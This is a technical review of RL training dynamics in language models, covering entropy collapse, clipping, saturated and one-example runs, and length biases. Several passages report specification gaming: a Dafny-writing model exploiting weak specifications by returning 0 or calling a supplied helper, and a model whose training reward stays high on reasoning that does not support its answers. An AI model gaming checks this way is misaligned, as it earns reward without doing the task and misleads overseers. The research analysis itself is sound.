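Many problems have more than one answer that earns full reward. A model can solve a quadratic equation by factoring or by completing the square, and a checker that compares only the final number gives both methods a reward of 1. Policy gradient still favors whichever method the model already uses more often.

### Why the commoner answer gains

Take a policy with a separate logit for each answer. Let p_A be the probability of answer A, z_A its logit and J the policy's average reward. Exact policy gradient changes z_A at the rate p_A × (A's reward − J). If A and B are both correct, each beats the average by 1 − J, so the gap between their logits changes at the rate

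d(z_A − z_B)/dt = (p_A − p_B)(1 − J).

This is positive whenever A is more common than B and the policy still fails sometimes. The failure rate 1 − J shrinks like 1/t, as it does with two answers, so the gap grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

The quantity e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) stays constant during training, which makes an exact solution possible. Suppose the policy starts with 30% on A, 20% on B and 50% on a single wrong answer. (Entropies here use natural logarithms.)

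| Success rate | Time t | A's share of right answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 9 | 69% | 0.88 |
| 99% | 66 | 83% | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 560 | 93% | 0.27 |
| 99.99% | 5,200 | 97% | 0.12 |

Between the third row and the last, the average reward rises by less than 0.01, which would be too small to see on most training curves, but B's share of the right answers falls from 17% to under 3%.

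Dynamic sampling and GRPO's division by the standard deviation both change only the time column, because each multiplies the push toward success and the push toward A by the same factor. With either one, a run can get further down the table in a fixed number of updates.

The update rule causes the narrowing, not the reward. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how logits translate into probabilities, changes each logit by its advantage, without the factor p_A. The logits of A and B then increase equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Real language models fit neither case exactly, because their answers share weights and Adam rescales the gradients.

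Plain policy gradient favors the answer that was already typical, which is nearly the opposite of the bizarre solutions in Yudkowsky's examples. But if the exploit in Geodesic's example becomes more common than honest work, training pushes the policy further toward the exploit as long as some attempts fail, even on tasks where both earn full reward.

### The entropy law and its tests

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a simple relation between a model's accuracy R and its entropy H during training:

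R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and it reaches b − a when no entropy is left. On this account, a model spends entropy to gain accuracy, and a model whose entropy has dropped to 0.07 can gain only about another 0.07a.

The relation does not hold across training methods. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and many variants of it. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42% and 46%. In one run, they held entropy near its starting level for most of training, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. The relation may describe how a GRPO run usually proceeds,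 but a model can evidently gain accuracy without losing that much entropy.

Cui and colleagues also explained what makes entropy fall. If an update changes the logits at one position in a response by Δz, the entropy there changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz),

where the covariance is over the tokens the policy might produce. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely gain the most. To predict this from rewards, the theory replaces Δz with the learning rate times p × advantage for plain policy gradient, or times the advantage alone for natural policy gradient.

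Two tests of this account seem to contradict each other. Jin and colleagues recorded both covariances throughout training in five settings and found only weak correlations with the actual changes in entropy. They suggest this is because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas they trained with AdamW. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared neighboring checkpoints from 11 runs, covering six training methods and two model sizes. The formula predicted the direction of 42 of the 44 entropy changes and explained 93.7% of their variance.

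The results are compatible because the tests check different steps of the argument. The formula that Yu and colleagues tested takes the change in the logits as its input. In that form it is a standard first-order approximation, which holds for any optimizer if the changes are small enough. Jin and colleagues used advantages instead, so their test also required the advantages to predict how the logits would move in a single noisy step. The advantages probably failed to predict this. The R² of 0.937 is therefore weak evidence that rewards cause the collapse in the way the theory describes.

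### Random rewards and clipping

Researchers can separate the effects of drift from those of reward by assigning rewards at random. The reward then favors no answer, so any systematic change must come from the training method.

Clipping is one such source. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on the same batch of rollouts. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value when the batch was sampled, or from lowering it once it drops below 0.8 times that value. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 95% can never reach it, because the limit would be 114%. The upper limit therefore holds back only the less likely tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly keeps rare tokens from becoming rarer, which raises entropy.

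Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved these effects in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* for a simplified policy in which one token dominates at each position. Such dominance is common in language models. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps. With both limits at their usual distance of 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialized weights, whose token probabilities were nearly uniform.

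They then tested the effect with AdamW and real rewards. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and the optimizer's state, then varied only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005. These changes are tiny, but they could add up over the many updates in a run.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded a Qwen mathematics model by coin flip and also saw entropy fall with clipping, but it rose without clipping. In their theory, the rise is a second-order effect of random updates. With two options, such updates raise entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability above 82.4%, and lower it otherwise.

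Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve accuracy. Shao and colleagues reported that such rewards greatly improved the scores of Qwen mathematics models and credited the upper clipping limit, which favors answers the model was already likely to give. Park and colleagues give a similar explanation, that random rewards mainly lower entropy, which in turn influences reasoning. Chen and colleagues reject both explanations. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping while entropy rose, and clipping could make accuracy decline. With harder training problems, the clipped model's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

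Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, while the effect of clipping keeps the same sign and can accumulate, like the slow drift of weights under label noise. Their runs without clipping are stronger evidence than this calculation, because they show that a model can improve without either clipping or falling entropy.

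Clipping has no effect in a fully saturated GRPO run unless dynamic sampling fills the batches with the answer checker's errors. If those errors are random, clipping with the usual limits would probably narrow the policy further.

### Collapse in real runs

Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy so large that a model's rollouts barely differ. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions using a search tool. In the agent's first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The reward plateaued below its maximum, with the agent still answering many questions wrong.

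Training more heavily on the same data can worsen the loss of variety. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, final entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.018. The training reward rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Cutting the training set from about 17,000 problems to about 600 also lowered final entropy, to between 0.02 and 0.03.

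Token entropy is an indirect measure of variety, because a model's wording can become less varied while its methods stay equally varied. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of methods directly by grouping valid solutions by core strategy. They then calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. This number is three when three strategies are equally common, and a rarely used strategy adds little to it.

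Every trained model that could be evaluated had lost some variety, but each kept between 84% and nearly 100% of its original effective number. Even GTPO, which drove token entropy close to zero early in training, kept 84% in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one. Most of the entropy it lost therefore probably came from wording and from wrong answers. GTPO also had the lowest share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. For the smaller model, this share was 85.6%, down from 92.8% before training. Each configuration had only one run, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

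Variety can also disappear before reinforcement learning begins. In supervised training on example solutions, cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the solution shown, even when others are just as good. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same examples for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then gave each version the same GRPO training. More supervised training raised the success rate on single attempts from 15% to 19% and lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The order reversed after GRPO, when the estimated chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 81% for the version with the least supervised training and at 48% for the version with the most.

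Failure, not saturation, caused this collapse. The most heavily trained version is the coding model mentioned earlier, whose success rate fell to 2% during GRPO. A larger evaluation after training also found a much smaller gap, 60% against 55%. In a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, all versions peaked between 86% and 89%. Its most heavily trained version started GRPO with an entropy of 0.185, lower than the best Qwen version's, but with a success rate of 41%. Low entropy alone therefore did not make a run fail, but it seems to have been harmful when the model also failed most of the time.

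### Counterforces

In the example with two right answers, the optimal policy with an entropy bonus gives A and B equal probability, no matter how unequal they were at the start. But the bonus also encourages the policy to put probability on wrong answers, which far outnumber the right ones for a language model.

Suppose one token earns 1 at some position and 100,000 others earn 0. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the optimal policy gives each wrong token e^(−1/τ) times the probability of the right one. The wrong tokens together have a probability of 0.02% at τ = 0.05 and 82% at τ = 0.1.

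Verma found that, with the search agent, a small bonus did not stop the collapse and a larger one made the outputs incoherent. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. It does have one in the softmax model, but the calculation suggests that the useful range can be narrow. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus that grows stronger while entropy is below a target and weaker otherwise. With the target set at the entropy before training, average accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO.

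Asymmetric clipping instead loosens the limit on how much an update can raise a rare token's probability. DAPO raises the upper clipping distance from 0.2 to 0.28. Jin and colleagues found that this change alone raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. Average accuracy fell by one point, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit in three runs. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed.

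A higher upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse in Verma's agent. Clipping is one of several causes of narrowing, and the push toward the more common answer in the equation above exists even without it.

Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, discards the gradient on a small share of the tokens whose probability and advantage vary together most strongly. It was the first method to hold the search agent's entropy in a stable range, which settled at around 0.73 and then declined slowly toward 0.64 by step 750. Verma also reports that accuracy rose between steps 500 and 750, but it was measured on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of around 16 percentage points.

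Clip-Cov did less well elsewhere. When Yu and colleagues trained their larger model with it, accuracy on MATH fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers reached the length limit. Jin and colleagues found that discarding the gradient on randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages preserved less entropy than Clip-Cov but gave almost the same average accuracy (44.9% against 45.0%).

They chose tokens with positive advantages because they consider these the main cause of entropy collapse. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left entropy at 0.88, while training only on those with zero or positive advantages reduced it to 0.015. The protection that negative advantages provide should weaken near saturation, because penalizing a sampled failure in the softmax policy raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. When failures are rare,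 this also favors the most common correct answer.

### When low entropy is just competence

A model that has learned to avoid mistakes should have lower entropy than one that guesses. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of whole responses into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + J × H(right answers) + (1 − J) × H(wrong answers),

where J is the success rate. The first part is uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the other two are the variety within each kind.

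This formula shows how much of the entropy drop in the table above comes from learning and how much from narrowing. As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, total entropy halves, and the whole net fall comes from the formula's first part, so the policy is mainly becoming more reliable. After saturation, between 99% and 99.99%, entropy falls by another 0.39, and 86% of that fall is lost variety among right answers.

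Real models also seem to lose some entropy by becoming more competent. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 trained models, even when they compared responses to the same questions, so removing failures should lower average entropy. For the models that Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics, scores on a coding benchmark were higher when entropy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.89.

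A model can also become more confident without becoming more competent. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them, which makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to decide when to stop and restart a run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could make up to 75 rounds of tool calls per task. A run counts as collapsed when average entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while the average score has barely changed, and both conditions persist over several checks. Falling entropy with a rising score does not count. After a collapse, the trainer returns to an earlier checkpoint, restores the optimizer's state, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶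 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

In the reported run, training restarted from step 20. By step 25, entropy had recovered and validation scores were higher than in the original continuation. This doesn't establish that the entropy bonus caused the improvement, because it is a single five-step restart in which two settings changed together.

The rule also does not distinguish a stuck policy from one that has finished learning. In the table, entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.12 while the success rate stays above 99%, which would meet both conditions. Restarting with a stronger bonus could still recover answer B, but there would be almost no reward left to gain.

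## Runs continued after the training reward levelled off

A run on thousands of problems may take very long to reach the maximum reward, or never reach it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a single mathematics problem, which let it reach the maximum reward in under 100 steps. They then kept training for up to about 2,000 steps.

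### One problem for 2,000 steps

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first problem, the wind's pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.70, but the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in only 6%, so it could already do the problem and mainly had to learn the dataset's slightly wrong final number.

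At each step, the trainer filled a batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy. It used GRPO with a reward of 1 for the listed answer and 0 for anything else, plus weight decay, a small KL penalty and a small entropy bonus.

In one run, training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. A second run, which used a geometry problem about a circle, also saturated before step 100, and its average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. At their best, the two runs averaged 35.0% and 35.7%, up from 17.6% before training. A run on 1,209 problems reached 35.9%. Its training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps, but its test scores improved little after step 1,000.

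As training continued, the model's responses to the training problem deteriorated. At step 500 it solved the sail problem in a few clean lines, and at step 1,300 it wrote longer solutions in different styles. By step 1,860 it was writing a long jumble of several languages and scraps of code that still contained the correct calculation. Wang and colleagues place the start of this breakdown at about step 1,400 for the sail problem and 1,800 for the circle problem, after more than a million sampled responses for each.

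The same model still wrote readable solutions to test problems, and at step 1,860 it solved 74% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Test scores alone would not have revealed the breakdown. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise concludes that good test results do not rule out overfitting to the training problems.

The late gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, and steps 1,540 and 2,000 have the highest test averages, so each gain compares a chosen peak with an ordinary earlier checkpoint. For the circle problem, the gain is also measured from step 500 instead of from saturation. Changing the numerical precision of the stored weights moved the untrained model's average from 17.6% to 19.6%. A gain of 3.4 points isn't far above that 2-point difference, but 9.9 points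 is hard to explain this way.

### What kept pushing

Wang and colleagues repeated the sail run with different parts of the training objective switched on. The table gives each run's best MATH500 score.

| Active terms | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8% |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 74.8% |
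| Policy gradient, entropy bonus | 75.6% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0% |

They conclude that the policy gradient causes most of the effect and that the effect differs from grokking, which depends heavily on weight decay. The last row is weak evidence for that difference. A KL penalty has zero gradient while the policy still equals the reference model, so it can't start changing the model by itself. Weight decay at their settings shrinks each weight by one part in a hundred million per update, which is again small enough for 32-bit rounding to erase. That run therefore left the model unchanged, and its 39.0% is close to the 39.6% that the untrained model scored in 32-bit precision. Stronger weight decay might have had an effect.

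The table is also weak evidence about the period after saturation, because most of the improvement came in the first 60 steps. Scores over time are more useful for judging the late gains. Without the entropy bonus, the average hardly improved after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common, added another 0.8.

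These results fit the way GRPO treats a nearly solved problem. At a success rate of 99.9%, few groups of eight contain a failure, but with 128 groups per step, about one group per step does, and only 36% of steps have no failures. Between steps 100 and 1,540, that adds up to nearly 1,500 groups that still contribute to the gradient. If the success rate rose to 99.99%, only about one step in ten would contain a failure. A reward curve rounded to whole percentages would look the same in both cases.

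Wang and colleagues explain the late gains in much the same way. In their account, the entropy bonus keeps the responses varied, varied responses are occasionally wrong, and each mistake produces a gradient. They found that the policy gradient was still above zero after step 100. The temperature result also supports this account, since a higher temperature produces more mistakes without adding anything to the objective.

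The bonus matters despite its small weight of 0.001 because it acts on every token of a language model's long response, including the many tokens that don't affect the final answer. When all eight answers in a group are correct, only the equally small KL penalty opposes it. In the two-answer problem, a bonus with the same weight would have almost no effect.

Without the reward, the bonus raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4% within 20 steps, but accuracy then fell to zero as the outputs became random. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the solved problem limits exploration. The bonus pushes the model to try new ways of writing, and the policy gradient penalizes those that lead to a wrong answer.

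The bonus could also explain the gibberish, because it favors unpredictable tokens everywhere, while the reward depends only on the final answer. Entropy and response length on the training problem both rose markedly after about step 1,300 in the sail run and 1,700 in the circle run, shortly before the text broke down. An equally long run without the bonus would test this explanation.

If this explanation is right, the sail run comes fairly close to what Yudkowsky describes, where the main goal is already met and a minor secondary term pushes everything the goal doesn't constrain to a bizarre extreme. This extreme behaviour did not spread to other prompts, though. The visible change on test problems was more frequent use of "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate", which looks more like useful checking than noise.

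MATH500 accuracy also depends on which answer is listed as correct. When Wang and colleagues changed that answer to 4, the model learned to give it and training accuracy saturated as before, but MATH500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. When they listed an answer that the model never guessed, it never earned a reward, and MATH500 accuracy reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone.

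### Format correction as a rival explanation

The benchmarks take the model's final answer from a marked box. Before training, only about 60% of its MATH500 responses contained this box. About 40% of responses ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from giving a final answer. Training could therefore raise test scores without making the model better at mathematics.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the run that rewarded the correct answer. The six-benchmark average rose to 29.2%, compared with 35.0% for the correct-answer run. Learning the format could account for about 80% of that run's gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of its gain in the average.

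It explains much less of the improvement after saturation, as the progress of the sail run shows.

| Step | MATH500 responses with a boxed answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

After step 60, the share of boxed answers fell slightly while accuracy rose by 4.2 points. When a second language model graded whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, accuracy also rose, from 70.6% to 74.6%. So something other than format improved, although the 4.2-point gain is only 21 problems and step 1,860 was again the best checkpoint of the run.

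When the training problem was shortened to ask only for the cube root of 2048, the trained model averaged 30.0%, barely more than with the format reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full problem helps because its solution has more steps that can vary, giving the entropy bonus more reasoning to explore.

The model had much of the ability before training. Showing the untrained model the sail problem with a solution it had written itself raised its MATH500 score to 59.0%. Doing the same with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the problem.

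The late gains also depend on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, test scores declined before step 200 in almost every version of the training. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but improved for longer when trained on four or sixteen.

Other groups have found narrower benefits from training on single problems. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on one logic puzzle improved accuracy on puzzles of the same type but hardly on other types. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained vision-language models on one problem after another. In a 4-billion-parameter model, training collapsed on the second problem. In another sequence, the MATH500 score was two points lower, at 84.8%, after 200 steps on the fourth problem.

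### Fast saturation and memorization

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared many models trained on as few as eight problems. They defined saturation as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in that run. A run that levels off at 0.6 would count as saturated, so the saturation step can mark either a plateau or the ceiling. They measured the gain on test problems up to that step and the largest further gain at any later checkpoint. Quantum Lock, in the table below, is a type of puzzle.

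| Model and training problems | Saturation step | Test | Gain before (points) | Largest gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | MATH500 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 170 | MATH500 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 55 | MATH500 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph puzzles | 150 | Quantum Lock | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, graph puzzles | 29 | Quantum Lock | 10.1 | 7.1 |

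In mathematics, almost all the improvement came before saturation. The Llama model saturated fastest and improved least on new problems, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to memorization. Llama reached a perfect training reward, but its reasoning steps often did not support its final answer, according to grades from a language model. Llama also fitted wrong answers easily. Its training reward rose nearly as fast even when Rahman and colleagues replaced most of the listed answers with the model's own most common mistake.

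In the two-answer problem, the gradient was small because the policy had learned the only thing there was to learn. Llama's reward was equally saturated, but the model still had a lot to learn about mathematics. Its gradient was small because poor reasoning already earned the full reward, so the reward could not push the model toward better reasoning.

On the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B saturated within 29 steps, but its later gain of 7.1 points is the largest in the table. Early saturation doesn't always mean that further training is useless. It also leaves more of the run in the "after" column, and picking the best later checkpoint inflates every figure in that column. The −1.9 is odd, because by the paper's definition the largest later gain can't be below zero.

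Rahman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With eight problems, Rahman and colleagues' model gained at most 1.5 points on MATH500 after saturation, while Wang and colleagues' model gained 4.2 points after step 60 of the sail run. The objective Rahman and colleagues describe has a KL penalty but no entropy bonus, which fits the finding that the sail run stopped improving without an entropy bonus. The runs also differed in their problems and batch sizes, so the bonus may not be the only reason for the difference in gains.

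Supervised training on worked reasoning made the Llama model saturate more slowly and generalize better, especially after extra pretraining on mathematical text. Rahman and colleagues recommend using compute for this preparation when both the reward and the test scores are flat. The preparation changed the model's reasoning as well as how quickly it saturated, so slower saturation may be a sign of better learning rather than its cause.

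### When only the test score has levelled off

In other long runs, the test score flattens or falls while the training reward keeps rising. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check code against a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1.0 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Tan used no KL penalty.

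The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, when the training reward was 0.595. By step 500 the training reward had risen to 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539. The training reward was still well below its maximum of 1.0 and had not levelled off, so ordinary pressure to raise it was still acting on the model. The late gains on training problems did not carry over to new problems.

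Tan interprets the late part of the run as overfitting. The stronger evidence for this is the gap between training and validation reward, which grew from 0.013 to 0.212. Validation reward also fell by 0.042 from its peak, but this could be chance, because the peak is the highest of many measurements and each has a standard error of about 0.03 (265 problems, one attempt each).

The model also exploited weak specifications. In one task, the specification only required a result of at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the prompt included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs deserved full reward under the rules as written. Tan examined only five logged validation prompts, but on these the programs became short and repetitive early in training, when shortcuts could still raise the reward. The shortcuts therefore arose under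 pressure from the original reward, before it levelled off. They also worked on validation problems, so they do not explain why the validation score fell behind.

Tan then removed tasks with trivial, unfaithful or leaky specifications and trained again. The validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. This time the training reward, which was far below its ceiling, also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. Overfitting would have raised the training reward, so this decline must have had another cause, which Tan does not identify in the thesis.

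*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. After the fifth pass, success on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, while single-attempt accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72%. Here again, the training reward was still rising after the validation score had levelled off.

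### Three more weeks of training for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) extended a much larger run after releasing Olmo 3, a family of open language models, in November 2025. According to a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, making extra passes through the same data. It released the result as Olmo 3.1.

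The model improved substantially. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for both versions on two tests of following precise instructions. The score rose from 89.0% to 93.8% on IFEval, which Ai2 used during development, and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar instructions. Data Phoenix also reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME mathematics problems and 4 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

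The original runs probably stopped too early, before the reward had saturated. In the original run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average reward was still rising in every domain. The large later gains of the 32-billion-parameter model suggest that its reward had not levelled off either. Ai2's trainer also uses a form of dynamic sampling, so solved prompts do not shrink the updates. Verma's warning that continuing a saturated run mostly wastes compute would not apply here.

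When Ai2 trained a model on a mixture of domains, the training reward in each domain stayed lower than when it trained on that domain alone, but test scores were similar or better. When it trained only on instruction-following tasks, the model's general chat responses got worse as its IFEval score rose. Ai2 suggests that mixing the data prevents some over-optimization.

Weight movement is also a poor guide to when a run has finished. *PRISM* measured an early slowdown in weight movement, but the training curves of one model family kept rising for hundreds of steps, and the model continued to solve problems it had always failed at first.

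The research group AIML-TUDA separately trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 1,850 steps, about one more pass through its original data, using the same method. Its *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports that instruction following and safety improved while reasoning held roughly steady. Reasoning may have been close to a plateau while the other skills could still improve, a difference that the average reward over the whole mixture would not show.

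## Answer length after accuracy has peaked

A reward that checks only the final answer does not depend on the length of the response, yet length can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. Wu (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the MATH12k competition problems, which took 93 steps. The trainer sampled four responses to each problem and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer in a marked box and 0 for anything else. Wu tried GRPO and two related methods, REINFORCE and RLOO. In every run, the average reward, the test accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts stopped improving before step 30.

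For the rest of the run, the model wrote less and less after its boxed answer. Most of this extra text came from a small share of extremely long responses, which became rarer. Responses containing code tended to continue longest after the answer, and code also became less common, so Wu considers code one cause of the extra text.

Accuracy probably flattened below its maximum. Wu links early plateaus to the limited ability of small models, and a model that still fails many problems keeps producing groups with both right and wrong answers. Those groups still changed the weights, which could affect answer length.

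### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The original version averages the loss over the response's tokens, which divides each token's contribution by the length of the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this treats short and long responses differently. For example, in a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

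| Response | Push per token, divided by own length | Push per token, divided by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Now suppose a response has given its final answer after 100 tokens, and the model either stops there or adds 900 tokens that don't change the answer. If it stops with probability s, the average push on the logit for stopping is

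s(1 − s) × A × (1/100 − 1/1,000),

where A is the advantage. This is positive after a right answer and negative after a wrong one, so the model learns to stop when it is right and to ramble when it is wrong. With a constant divisor the two fractions are equal and the push is zero.

If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the training updates cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The bias therefore has an effect only if right and wrong responses differ in some detectable way, such as signs of confusion in the text.

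Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems and found that GRPO's responses kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. It curbed the growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. They removed both divisions together, but only the division by length treats long and short responses differently. They also found this division in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it.

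This bias probably doesn't explain Wu's result. Wu's trainer averaged over all the tokens in a small batch, so if a batch held several responses, each token had the same weight regardless of response length. Ordinary pressure toward right answers is a more likely cause. Responses were limited to 1,500 tokens, so one with too much code could run out of room before giving an answer. If the checker read the last box in a response, rambling after a correct answer could also get the response marked wrong by adding another box.

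*Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging over all tokens has its own length bias. If a group's right answers have 100 tokens and its wrong ones have 1,000, the wrong answers supply ten times as many token updates, so penalties dominate. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaging over all tokens led average accuracy to fall from a peak of 48.4% to 43.5% by the last step, while with the original averaging it fell from 48.1% to 46.1%. But with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same data, averaging over all tokens gave higher final accuracy.

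### When the value estimate lags behind

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. If every response receives a reward of 1 but the value network predicts 0.95 throughout, each response ends 0.05 above the prediction. PPO passes this difference back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor λ, commonly 0.95, for each token it goes back.

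The token that ends a response after 100 tokens gets an advantage of 0.05. If the response instead continues for another 900 tokens, the token at that point gets 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The update therefore makes stopping more likely, even though both responses are correct and earn the same reward. If every response earns −0.5 and the network predicts −0.45, the reward is 0.05 lower than predicted, and the update makes continuing more likely.

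Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general pattern. For a response of T tokens, the average advantage is approximately

R / (T(1 − λ)),

where R is the final reward minus the last prediction. With R = 0.05, this is 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.001 for 1,000. To test the negative case, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward stayed at −0.5, and the responses grew longer as the loss fell.

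If the value network predicts the reward exactly, R is zero and the pull disappears. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the prediction always falls short, because a penalty keeps the value network close to its previous version. But that version's predictions also get closer to the true reward with every update, so the gap should shrink over a long training run. PPO can keep shortening correct answers after saturation, but the effect probably weakens as training continues.

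GRPO has no value network that could lag behind. When every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, so both length effects vanish. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on eight easy problems. Once the model solved them all, only the KL penalty remained in the loss, and progress stalled.

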